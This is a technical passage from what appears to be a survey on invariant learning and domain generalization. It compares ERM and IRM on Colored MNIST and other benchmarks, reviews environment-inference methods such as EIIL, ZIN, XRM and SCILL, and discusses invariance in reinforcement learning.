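cases. For large $K$, the bound for IRM has $4K$ in place of $2K$. With a million candidates and $\delta = 5\%$, that is only 4% more data, so neither method has a clear advantage.

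The result is different when some inputs are effects of the target or share a hidden cause with it. In the linear and polynomial models that Ahuja and colleagues study, ERM keeps using the spurious inputs even with unlimited data. IRM gets within a distance of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the ideal weights once it has

$$\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2K}{\delta}$$

cases. Halving that distance means dividing $\epsilon$ by four, which multiplies the required data by 16. The environments must also differ enough, and their number must grow in proportion to $n^p$ for $n$ inputs and a polynomial of degree $p$. With ten inputs and a cubic relation, that is on the order of 1,000 environments.

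Ahuja and colleagues tested these predictions on four versions of Colored MNIST. In all but the hybrid version, a shortcut that predicts the label from color is correct for 90% and 80% of the images in the two training environments and for 10% of the test images.

- **Covariate shift:** No labels are flipped. The researchers color images at random, then keep more of those whose color matches the label in training and more of those whose color doesn't match at test.
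- **Anti-causal:** This is the original task, in which the label determines the color, with some errors.
- **Confounded:** The random event that flips a label also influences the color. Color alone is then almost useless, but together with the digit it reveals which labels were flipped.
- **Hybrid:** The anti-causal rule colors 80% of the images and the confounded rule colors the rest. Color then matches the label in about 82% and 74% of the images in the two training environments and in 18% at test.

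The table gives test accuracy in percent for different numbers of training images.

| Version | ERM, 1,000 | IRM, 1,000 | ERM, 10,000 | IRM, 10,000 | ERM, 60,000 | IRM, 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 52.7 | 57.2 | 84.2 | 85.2 | 91.9 | 90.4 |
| Anti-causal | 22.0 | 22.9 | 25.3 | 39.6 | 28.0 | 67.2 |
| Confounded | 34.8 | 34.4 | 33.1 | 40.7 | 32.4 | 55.1 |
| Hybrid | 34.6 | 33.0 | 37.9 | 48.5 | 40.3 | 67.2 |

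Under covariate shift, more data eliminates ERM's reliance on color. In the other three versions, more data barely helps ERM, while IRM improves steadily. However, IRM has no advantage over ERM with 1,000 images, and even with the most data, its accuracy on the confounded version is only slightly above chance.

The researchers chose $\lambda$ by validating on the training environments, which normally favors ERM. But they allowed no value below 10,000, which ruled out anything close to ERM. The experiment therefore shows that IRM can succeed when someone already knows that the penalty should be large.

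A hidden common cause sometimes hurts ERM only slightly. In a simulated regression with such a cause, ERM's squared error in the weights was 1.48 with 50 cases, compared with 0.59 for IRM. With 2,000 cases both had an error of 0.07, because the hidden cause introduced little bias.

Ahuja and colleagues suggest a second reason for IRM's poor results on standard image collections: environments such as photographs and sketches may share too few feature values for IRM to compare. When environments do overlap, they propose a rough check, which is to train a separate ERM model on each and see how often the models disagree. Frequent disagreement suggests that the models rely on spurious features.

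### New kinds of input and changed correlations

In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) measured which shifts the standard data sets contain. They distinguished diversity shift, in which some features appear only in the training set or only in the test set, from correlation shift, in which features appear in both but their relation to the label changes. A data set with photographs for training and sketches for testing has diversity shift, and Colored MNIST has correlation shift.

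Let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions, and let $z$ be the features that don't determine the label. With $\mathcal{S}$ for the values of $z$ that occur in only one distribution and $\mathcal{T}$ for those that occur in both, the two measures are

$$D_{div} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{cor} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz.$$

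Both measures lie between 0 and 1. In a version of Colored MNIST where color disagrees with the label in 10% of training images and 90% of test images, the correlation shift is 0.8 and the diversity shift is 0. To estimate the measures on real images, Ye and colleagues train a network to predict whether a labeled image comes from the training or the test set, then examine the features it uses. On this version of Colored MNIST, they estimated a correlation shift of 0.67 and a diversity shift of 0.

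Most existing data sets turned out to have mainly one kind of shift. PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and the WILDS tumor slides have mostly diversity shift. Colored MNIST, a modified version of the celebrity face data set CelebA, and the animal and vehicle photographs in NICO have mostly correlation shift.

Ye and colleagues then compared ERM with 15 other methods. A method gained a point for each data set where it beat ERM by more than ERM's standard error, and lost a point for each where it trailed ERM by more than that. The table shows the percent accuracy of six of the methods. RSC suppresses the features a network relies on most, and MMD matches feature distributions between environments.

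| Method | Diversity shift, average | Points | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.5 | 0 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 | 0 |
| RSC | 71.1 | +2 | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 | −1 |
| MMD | 69.7 | +2 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 | −1 |
| IRM | 70.3 | −1 | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 | 0 |
| V-REx | 70.0 | −1 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 | +1 |
| Worst-environment training | 68.9 | −1 | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 | +1 |

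RSC and MMD lead under diversity shift, V-REx and worst-environment training lead under correlation shift, and no method beats ERM on both. However, the points are a crude measure, because MMD gets two points despite a lower average than ERM, and V-REx's only point comes from Colored MNIST, where the researchers chose the settings using test data.

These results show that testing on the wrong kind of shift can't be the only reason for the penalties' poor record. IRM gains nothing under diversity shift, as its inventors would expect. But no method clearly beats ERM on CelebA and NICO either, even though correlations do change in those datasets.

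Later work also describes the usual image collections as a narrow test. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the makers of NICO++, a successor to NICO with 200,000 images, measured the shifts in earlier data sets and found only a small range. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) froze a pretrained network so that only the training objective differed. The averages for ERM and IRM then differed by at most 0.4 points on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home.

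### Benchmarks that can't reveal reliance on spurious features

On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on data like the training set are also more accurate in new environments. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line", and many take it as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the pattern shows a fault in the benchmarks. If relying on a spurious feature also improves accuracy in the test environment, the benchmark can't detect that reliance.

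In Colored MNIST, for example, a digit classifier is right 75% of the time in every environment, and a color classifier is right 85% of the time in training. If color is right 80% of the time at test, the color classifier is more accurate in both training and test, and the benchmark rewards reliance on color. The digit classifier does better at test only if color's accuracy falls below 75%. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, state the general requirement that the spurious correlation must reverse in the new environment, or its signal must become weak enough compared with the noise.

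Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading data sets they audited still showed accuracy on the line. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations.

The choice of a single training environment can also determine whether the same methods look fragile or robust. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) starts from the three-environment Colored MNIST, in which color matches the label in 90%, 80% or 10% of images. Adding a fourth environment with 70% matches left a large gap between the worst and the typical environment. Adding one with 20% matches instead nearly closed the gap, because the training data then always included an environment where color usually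 indicated the wrong label.

Accuracy on the line could still mean that damaging shifts are uncommon in practice, which would make ERM a reasonable choice. But Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that average accuracy can hide such shifts. Suppose a shortcut is right on 95% of ordinary test images and 10% of unusual ones, while a stable rule is right on 85% of both. If a tenth of the images are unusual, the shortcut scores 86.5% overall and still looks better than the stable rule.

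OODSelect searches a test set for groups of examples on which accuracy on the line fails, and it found such groups in widely used benchmarks. The groups were semantically coherent, which makes it more likely that the models share a real weakness and that the search didn't just pick out unrelated odd examples.

### Causal features in 16 prediction tasks

The strongest evidence against choosing causal features comes from tabular data, where each column has a known meaning. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they used published research to pick features that almost certainly influence the target, and a larger set of "arguably causal" ones. They trained models on each set and on all the features, and tested them in new domains, such as a different group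 of people.

In the diabetes task, the causal features include education and past smoking. Obesity is arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure is an effect of diabetes, so only the full set contains it. The main results, from 42,000 trained models, were:

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features gave the highest accuracy in both training and new domains, within error bars | 16 of 16 |
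| Models on causal features did little more than predict the most common label | 7 of 16 |
| Accuracy fell significantly less in the new domain with all features than with causal ones | 7 of 16 |
| Adding effects of the target to causal features improved accuracy in the new domain | 5 of 5 |
| IRM, REx and three related methods failed to beat standard models on arguably causal features | 8 of 8 |
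| ICP reported any causes | 1 of 6 |

Some of these comparisons are lopsided. For hospital mortality, only five of the 7,491 features counted as causal. But the arguably causal set had 1,445 features and didn't beat the full set either. Nastl and Hardt also tried removing features one at a time and drew 500 random subsets per task. Only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, had subsets that clearly beat the full set. All of those subsets left out the skill being tested, which is plainly a cause.

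Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the features Nastl and Hardt labeled causal weren't stable. In three of the tasks with the largest gaps, many of these features were among those whose relation to the target changed most, including birthplace and race in the income task. That relation hardly changed for many non-causal features, so using them helped. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misjudged some causes or lacked data on others.

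They also simulate a target $y = ax + s\,b^\top r + \text{noise}$, where $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ contains the other features, and $s$ changes from 1 in training to −1 at test. If $b^\top r$ is independent of $x$, and $b^\top r$ and the noise each have variance 1, a model that uses all the features has a squared error of 1 in training and 5 at test. A model that uses only $x$ has an error of 2 in both. This illustrates the value of stable features more than of causal ones, because $r$ also helps to produce $y$ in the equation as written.

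The reply explains why the causal labels failed, but if it is right, experts' knowledge of causes was a poor guide to stability. It also fits the failure of IRM and REx, because a penalty has little to remove if the non-causal features are already stable.

Nastl and Hardt agree that their results don't contradict causal theory, but argue that its assumptions seldom hold in such data. As one explanation for ERM's success, they note that if two domains are reweighted versions of each other, the classifier with the fewest errors in one is also the best in the other. This holds when the weights depend only on the inputs, which is covariate shift again.

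### What a fair test would contain

A fair test of invariance needs a shift that makes the spurious features worse predictors than the invariant ones. Its training environments must also differ enough to show that the spurious features are unreliable, but not so much that ERM already learns to ignore them. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why ERM often wins on realistic benchmarks: the available environments usually aren't enough to identify the invariant features, and those features may predict the target poorly. A benchmark should therefore report how well a model could do with the invariant features alone, as the Colored MNIST experiments do with grayscale images.

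The size of the shift should vary as well, since a method that guards against large shifts may be needlessly cautious under small ones.

Kostin and colleagues study linear regression when a few labeled cases from the new environment are available to choose between candidate sets of features. They show that causal knowledge helps if the candidates' risks in that environment differ by more than roughly the logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by the number of labeled cases. Below that threshold, no algorithm can reliably pick the better candidate. Large shifts widen these differences, so fewer labeled cases are enough.

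Researchers should report results under both diversity and correlation shift, with separate scores for groups in which a shortcut fails. They should also fix the rule for choosing $\lambda$ before they see any test data.

For images, the test environment must also be new to the pretrained network. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* warns that pretrained weights can leak information about it. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, point out that web-scraped datasets cover so many styles that they may already contain the test domain. Sketches, for example, are not a new environment for a network pretrained on millions of them. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, likewise ask whether recent gains come from better training methods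 or only from stronger pretraining. Comparing methods on the same pretrained network helps answer that question, but the pretrained weights can still leak information about the test domain.

Nastl and Hardt name two real tasks where earlier research suggests causal methods may help: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside the hospital, and predicting deaths in the hospital after a change in its clinical information system. Such a change can alter how staff record a patient's condition without altering the illness.

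## Learning without environment labels

Invariance methods require a label for the environment each case came from, but often nobody recorded one. Even where labels exist, they may not divide the data in a way that exposes the spurious features. In November 2026, Lopez-Paz wrote that the lack of a recipe for choosing environments "remains a central obstacle", and suggested testing invariance with language models. Other researchers try to find useful environments in the pooled data. Their methods sometimes perform as well as those that use human labels, but pooled data alone isn't enough to determine which features are invariant, so each method depends on an assumption about how spurious features differ from invariant ones.

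### Splitting the data by a model's mistakes

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, look for the split that makes an ordinary model appear as unstable as possible. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model $\Phi$ on the pooled data, usually with ERM.
2. Keep this model fixed and split the data into two environments so as to maximize its IRMv1 penalty.
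3. Train a new model on these environments with IRM or a similar method.

In the second step, each of the $N$ cases has an adjustable probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. Gradient steps on these probabilities maximize

$$\sum_{e}\Big\|\nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell(w\cdot\Phi(x_i),\,y_i)\Big\|.$$

On Colored MNIST, the reference model relies on color, which matches the label in 85% of the pooled training images. If the model is always 85% confident, the derivative is −0.26 for an image whose color matches its label, because more confidence would lower its loss, and 1.47 for an image whose color doesn't match. The derivatives cancel over the whole training set. The penalty is largest when one environment contains all the matching images and the other contains the rest.

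Color always predicts the label correctly in one inferred environment and always incorrectly in the other, while the digit is right 75% of the time in both, so IRM drops color. The signal is much weaker in the original environments, where color matches the label 80% and 90% of the time. The color model's IRMv1 penalties add up to 0.015 there, compared with 2.24 in the inferred environments.

Without environment labels, EIIL reached a test accuracy of 68.4 ± 2.7%, compared with 65.5 ± 2.3% for IRM with the original environments and 13.8% for ERM. Its lead over IRM is about the size of the spread between runs. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) reports a similar score of 68.0%, and also uses EIIL to apply IRM to data from a single original environment.

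EIIL fails when the reference model relies on the invariant feature. Creager and colleagues showed this by changing the share of labels they flipped. When they flip only 5%, the digit predicts the label correctly 95% of the time in training, so ERM relies on it more than on color. EIIL then splits the images by whether the digit matches the label. Color predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in both of the resulting environments, so IRM uses color and ignores the digit. EIIL did at least as well as IRM when they flipped more than 20% of the labels, but it failed when they flipped less than 10%, where ERM did well. When they replaced the reference model with one programmed to use only color, EIIL did well at every level of noise.

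EIIL can also do worse when its reference model is trained for too long, so on Waterbirds Creager and colleagues trained theirs for only one pass through the data. They then trained the final model to minimize its loss on the worst inferred environment, instead of using IRM. Its accuracy on the worst group was 78.7%, compared with 60.3% for ERM and 84.6% for the same training with true group labels.

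On the WILDS toxic-comment dataset, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%. However, the researchers tuned the reference model on validation data with group labels, and the model they selected gave every comment the same prediction. It therefore misclassified every comment with one label and none with the other, so the inferred environments corresponded to the two labels.

### Two processes with the same pooled data

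*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can reliably identify the invariant features from pooled data alone. In its example, a digit, a color and a label each have two possible values. Digit and color both match the label in 63.75% of the pooled cases, only the digit matches in 11.25%, only the color matches in 21.25%, and neither matches in 3.75%. Two different processes, each with two environments of equal size, produce exactly these percentages.

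| Invariant feature | Digit matches the label | Color matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 75% in both environments | 80% and 90% |
| Color | 80% and 70% | 85% in both environments |

The process in the top row is Colored MNIST. In the other process, color determines the label, with some errors, and the label influences the digit. The two processes have identical pooled distributions, so more data can't help a learner tell them apart. Suppose the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time at test. If the digit is the invariant feature, a rule that uses the digit is right 75% of the time and a rule that uses color is right 10% of the time. If color is invariant, the digit rule is right 10% of the time and the color rule 85%.

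Lin and colleagues trained networks on images from both processes. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Environment labels | Digit invariant | Color invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM on the invariant feature alone | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL assumes that ordinary training picks up the spurious feature, which is true in only one of these cases. IRM succeeds in both because it uses the environment labels to identify which relation changed. More generally, Lin and colleagues prove that, under their model of pooled environments, one can always construct another process with the same pooled distribution but different invariant features. Without further information, a method therefore succeeds only if its assumption happens to fit the data.

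### Assuming that spurious relations vary the most

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, argue that even correct environment labels can be too coarse. In their example, 90% of the cats in both training environments are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass, so the background looks invariant. Only the relation between the photographer's signature and the animal differs between the environments. Separating the exceptions from the other photographs within each environment would show that the background is not invariant, because its relation to the animal would reverse between the two groups.

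Heterogeneous risk minimization (HRM) alternates between finding environments and selecting features. It first fits several regressions to the pooled data and clusters the cases by which regression predicts them best. It then treats the clusters as environments and selects features using a penalty on differences in gradient between clusters. Next, it clusters the cases again using only the features it rejected. Without the invariant features, differences between the unstable relations should be easier to see, and better clusters should improve the selection.

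This assumes that the spurious features' relation to the target varies strongly between the hidden sources, while the invariant features stay informative across them. Liu and colleagues prove that the correct environments lead to the correct features, and that a suitable split exists given the correct features. These results don't guarantee that alternating between the two steps will find the correct features or a suitable split.

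*Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (HRM) reports a simulation with 2,000 training cases, 95% from one source and 5% from another where the spurious relation was reversed, and ten test environments. The largest error across those environments was 0.465 for HRM, 0.472 for IRM with the true source labels, 0.608 for ERM and 0.613 for EIIL. With only one round of clustering and selection, HRM's largest error was 0.577, so repeating these steps helped. But in a simulated classification task by Lin and colleagues, HRM's accuracy stayed at 50%, the same as guessing. HRM also requires a list of variables to choose from, though *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) extends it to learned features.

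### Assuming that spurious features are the easiest to learn

Methods that split data by a model's mistakes need a model that relies only on the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, an ordinary network correctly classifies about half of the birds on unusual backgrounds, so its mistakes separate the groups poorly. Researchers have usually dealt with this by choosing when to stop training using validation data with human group labels. Without such labels, EIIL's worst-group accuracy falls from 78.7% to 64.5% on Waterbirds and from 77.8% to 41.7% on the CelebA faces.

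*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for environment labels by making the network rely even more on the spurious feature. Its method, cross-risk minimization (XRM), trains two networks, each on a random half of the data. During training, each network also predicts the labels of the other half. When a network confidently predicts the wrong label, XRM usually replaces the correct label with that prediction, and the other network then trains on the changed label. With two classes, a wrong prediction made with 90% confidence replaces the label 80% of the time. The networks therefore reinforce each other's reliance on whatever they learn first.

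Pezeshki and colleagues choose the settings that change the most labels. They then compare both networks' predictions with the original labels, putting every example that either network gets wrong in one environment and the rest in the other. They train the final model to improve performance on its worst combination of label and environment. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, always measured on the human-defined groups.

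| Data set | No environments | Human labels | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 68.4 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 68.6 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| Toxic comments | 66.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| Colored MNIST | 9.9 | 10.1 | 69.7 |
| Photographs (MetaShift) | 72.5 | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| Photographs (ImagenetBG) | 78.3 | 78.2 | 78.2 |

XRM averages eight points higher than human labels, but Colored MNIST accounts for all of this lead. On the other six data sets, XRM averages 79.5% without using any environment labels, which is close to the 80.1% for human labels and well above the 70.3% for training without environments. On five image data sets from DomainBed, CORAL averaged 62.8% with XRM's environments and 64.2% with human ones, compared with 61.1% for ERM.

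Pezeshki and colleagues accept the impossibility result and show where their own method fails. They made two pairs of Colored MNIST versions, and the pooled data is identical within each pair. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Pooled training data | Invariant feature | ERM | XRM | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit matches in 75%, color in 85% | Digit | 37 | 71 | 75 |
| Digit matches in 75%, color in 85% | Color | 85 | 57 | 85 |
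| Digit matches in 85%, color in 75% | Digit | 67 | 82 | 85 |
| Digit matches in 85%, color in 75% | Color | 75 | 40 | 75 |

XRM beats ERM whenever the digit is invariant, even if the digit is also the more reliable feature in training. When color is invariant, XRM discards it because color is easier to learn, and ERM does much better. XRM is therefore a good choice when there is reason to believe that the easy feature is a shortcut. It succeeds on Waterbirds and similar data sets partly because of how researchers choose benchmarks. These data sets mostly exist because networks take an easy shortcut on them.

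### When inferred groups are good enough

Even if the reference model relies only on spurious features, splitting the data by its mistakes may not expose all of those features. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) give two conditions that inferred groups must meet. The researchers assume that the invariant and spurious features are independent given the label.

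- **Falsity exposure:** If any function of the spurious features helps predict the label, its relation to the label must differ between groups.
- **Label balance:** The labels must occur in the same proportions in every group.

A second spurious feature can violate the falsity condition. Suppose color matches the label in 90% of training images and a small patch matches it in 80%, independently of color given the label. When the two conflict, the reference model follows color, so its mistakes are the images where color doesn't match the label. The patch matches the label in 80% of the images the model classifies correctly and 80% of those it misclassifies, so it looks invariant and IRM keeps it.

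Label proportions that differ between groups cause the opposite error, penalizing an invariant feature. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a label given the digit equal the label's odds in the group times a factor that depends only on the digit. If the label's odds differ between groups, the digit's relation to the label differs too. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, the ratio of one label to the other was 2.87 in one of EIIL's groups and 0.17 in the other.

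Chen and colleagues propose a method, SCILL, that meets both conditions if the reference model is ideal. It divides the data into groups by the reference model's prediction until that prediction no longer helps predict the label within any group. Then it reweights the cases to balance the labels. With a reference model that uses only color, the groups on Colored MNIST would be the red images and the green images. Color is constant within each group, and after reweighting both labels are equally common in each, so color no longer helps predict the label.

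On digits with both a spurious color and a spurious patch, SCILL reached 67.5% test accuracy with the IRM penalty, compared with 51.0% for EIIL and a possible 75%. These scores are for settings chosen without test data. When test data was used to choose them, SCILL's score stayed at 67.5% but EIIL's rose to 63.6%, so part of SCILL's advantage is that it is easier to tune.

On sentence pairs where shared words no longer signal implication, SCILL scored 69.8%, EIIL 65.4% and ERM 64.9%. The reference model in this test used hand-made features of the sentences' syntax, so the researchers had supplied their own knowledge of which features were spurious. The impossibility result implies that this kind of information is necessary.

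### Using time, location and other information

Lin and colleagues get around their own theorem by using additional information $Z$ about each case, such as the date or place of a measurement. Their method, ZIN, learns a function $\rho$ that uses only $Z$ to sort the cases into $K$ environments. It solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\ldots,w_K}\ R(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R^k(w\circ\Phi)-R^k(w_k\circ\Phi)\Big],$$

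where $R$ is the pooled risk, $R^k$ is the part of it that comes from inferred environment $k$, and $w_k$ is a predictor fitted to that environment alone. The penalty is the amount by which separate predictors would lower the risk. The function $\rho$ makes this amount as large as possible, and $\Phi$ keeps it small by avoiding unstable features.

When the task is to select from a list of features, Lin and colleagues prove that two conditions are both sufficient and necessary, given some further assumptions:

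- Once the invariant features are known, no split based on $Z$ gives further information about the target.
- For every spurious feature, some split based on $Z$ changes its relation to the target.

The method drops some invariant features if the data violate the condition on them, and it keeps some spurious features if the data violate the condition on those. In the example with two processes, the date would be enough if each environment covered a different year, because it would show which of the two features, color or digit, changed its relation to the label and which did not.

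A split violates the condition on invariant features if it can depend on the target or treat each case separately, as EIIL's can. Such a split could put every case with label 1 in one environment and every case with label 0 in the other, which would make even a true cause look unstable. $Z$ also can't be a direct cause or an effect of the target. For predicting an illness, a patient's admission date may qualify as $Z$, but diagnosis codes don't.

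Simulations with time as $Z$ support the theory. In one, an invariant feature matched the label in 90% of cases. A spurious feature matched it in 99.9% of cases in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. In the worst of four test environments, ZIN was 85.4% accurate, nearly the same as IRM with the true environments (85.5%). ERM scored 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%.

The choice of $Z$ matters on real data too. When trained on satellite data from elsewhere to classify land cover in Africa, ZIN scored 66.1% with location as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate, compared with 64.8% for EIIL and 58.3% for ERM. Lin and colleagues say ZIN scored lower with climate because climate itself helps predict land cover.

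Another test was to recognize smiles in CelebA, where gender was spuriously related to smiling. With one other facial attribute as $Z$, ZIN's worst accuracy was 47.6%, no better than ERM's. With seven, it rose to 67.3%, while IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. With more attributes, some split was more likely to expose the spurious relation. As Pezeshki and colleagues point out about environments in general, nobody can check whether the invariant features stay invariant without already knowing what they are. Choosing $Z$ therefore takes some knowledge of the causes.

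### Environments as hidden variables

Recent work often treats the environment as a hidden variable to estimate. This is much easier when we know which cases belong together, even if we don't know what distinguishes the groups. If the images in the two-process example came in large batches, each from one environment, we could tell from the match rates which process produced them. Either the color would match the label for about 80% of the images in some batches and 90% in others, or the digit would match it for about 80% in some batches and 70% in others.

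Data on physical systems often have this structure, because a whole sequence of measurements comes from one environment. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) assigns each sequence to an environment when neither the labels nor the number of environments is known. It looks for the assignment that makes prediction errors small, whereas EIIL looks for the one that makes a model appear unstable. *Meta-iLaD* (2026) estimates the hidden environment from a few examples that share it. It proves that, under its assumptions, one can identify the environment variable, the hidden state of the system and the law by which that state evolves.

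Recommendation systems face a version of the impossibility result. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* that records of users' choices don't determine which of their preferences are stable and which depend on a hidden environment. Unlimited data would not help, because different ways of separating the two fit the records equally well. They make the two identifiable by assuming that the environment's distribution depends on observed facts about the user and that the environment affects preferences through a polynomial relation. This works only if both assumptions are correct and the observed facts vary enough.

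Their model keeps the preferences that depend on the environment because they still help predict what a user wants now. It ranked first on all 12 measures of performance under shift, across three data sets. The tests included only kinds of users that also appeared in training.

Researchers can at least check whether constructed environments differ. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) measures how much information each input carries about the environment and treats less than 0.05 nats as too little for its invariance penalty to work. The original environments of Colored MNIST would fail this test. Red and green are equally common in both, so color alone carries no information about the environment. The environments differ in how color relates to the label, and that difference is enough for IRM to discard color.

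## Invariance in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards, without labeled examples of the right action. Like a classifier, it can learn to rely on spurious features. A robot that learns to wash dishes in one kitchen may use the wallpaper to find the sink and fail in a kitchen with different wallpaper.

In reinforcement learning, an environment is one version of the agent's world, such as one kitchen. The target can be the reward, the next state of the world or the best action, depending on the method. An invariant feature is a part of the agent's observations whose relation to the target is the same in every environment. Unlike a classifier, an agent influences its own data through its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. So the data can shift when the policy changes, even if the environment doesn't.

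### Decision processes and state abstractions

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to each next state $s'$. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, usually with less weight on later ones.

A state abstraction $\phi$ groups states that the agent can treat as the same. The grouping is a bisimulation if any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the same group satisfy

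$$r(s_1,a) = r(s_2,a), \qquad P(G \mid s_1,a) = P(G \mid s_2,a)$$

for every action $a$ and every group $G$. Two views of a kitchen that differ only in the wallpaper meet both conditions, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring the wallpaper. ICP requires a stable relation to one target, whereas bisimulation requires it for the reward and for the next group at once.

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, look for a grouping of observations that works across environments. In a block decision process, a hidden state generates what the agent observes, and each observation can come from only one state. Zhang and colleagues consider families of these processes that share hidden states, rewards and transitions but turn states into observations differently in each environment. For example, a robot's cameras or lighting might change while the physics stays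 the same.

### The causal ancestors of reward

Zhang and colleagues prove that keeping only the causal ancestors of the reward gives a bisimulation in every environment of such a family. The ancestors are the variables that affect the reward directly or through other variables. The agent needs the indirect causes because it must predict later rewards too. In CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but the next position and angle depend on the velocities of the cart and pole.

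The proof uses the fact that every cause of an ancestor of the reward is also an ancestor, so the ancestors' next values depend only on their present values and the action. Two observations that agree on the ancestors have the same reward and the same probability of leading to each group. The theorem assumes that variables affect one another only from one time step to the next, and that each environment changes only one variable, which is not an ancestor of the reward.

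If the variables are known and the relations are linear, ICP can search for the ancestors:

1. Run ICP with the reward as the target.
2. For each variable it returns, run ICP again with that variable's next value as the target.
3. Continue until no new variables appear, and keep all those found.

Dividing the error level $\alpha$ by the number of variables limits the total chance of a false inclusion to $\alpha$.

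However, the theorem requires training environments that leave the ancestors alone, while ICP needs environments that disturb them. If the ancestors are left alone, the agent starts from the same states everywhere, and its policy ignores the other variables, then the rewards have the same distribution in every environment. The subset with no inputs therefore passes the test, and ICP returns nothing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ICP can still find the right variables in environments that disturb the ancestors, but that the transitions then differ, so the variables no longer form a valid abstraction across all the environments.

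Their linear experiment used environments of this second kind. Two variables followed random walks, and a third was a noisy copy of the second variable's previous value. The noise in each variable differed across the three training environments. The procedure kept the first two variables. A predictor using only those two had no generalization error in new environments that fixed the third at other values. Least squares on all three variables failed because it gave the third some weight.

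### Learning the abstraction from images

For images, Zhang and colleagues train one network $\phi$ to extract the shared state and another to extract whatever is specific to each environment. They minimize

$$J_D + \alpha_R J_R - \alpha_C H(C(\phi)),$$

where $J_D$ is the error in predicting the next observation from both parts, $J_R$ is the error in predicting the reward from the shared part, and $\alpha_R$ and $\alpha_C$ are weights. A classifier $C$ tries to identify the environment from the shared part, and $H$ is the entropy of its answer, which is highest when it can only guess. The last term therefore favors features with the same distribution in every environment. This could remove useful information if the agent visits different states in different environments.

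They tested the method on simulated robots, with ten runs per experiment:

- **Background color:** The task was to predict the motion of a running robot, with two background colors in training and two new ones at test. Training on both environments with the new method gave lower test error than using one environment or pooling the two. IRM's loss started much higher and fell slowly, and IRM was hard to tune.
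- **Camera angle:** The network had to imitate an expert's actions from two camera angles, then from a third. Its test error rose during training, but much more slowly than that of the baselines.
- **A misleading copy:** The agent had to swing up a pole on a cart. An extra input equaled one of the true state variables times 1 or 2 in the training environments and times 3 at test. The true variable had added noise, which made the copy more attractive. The new method had a much smaller gap between training and test performance than ordinary training or IRM.

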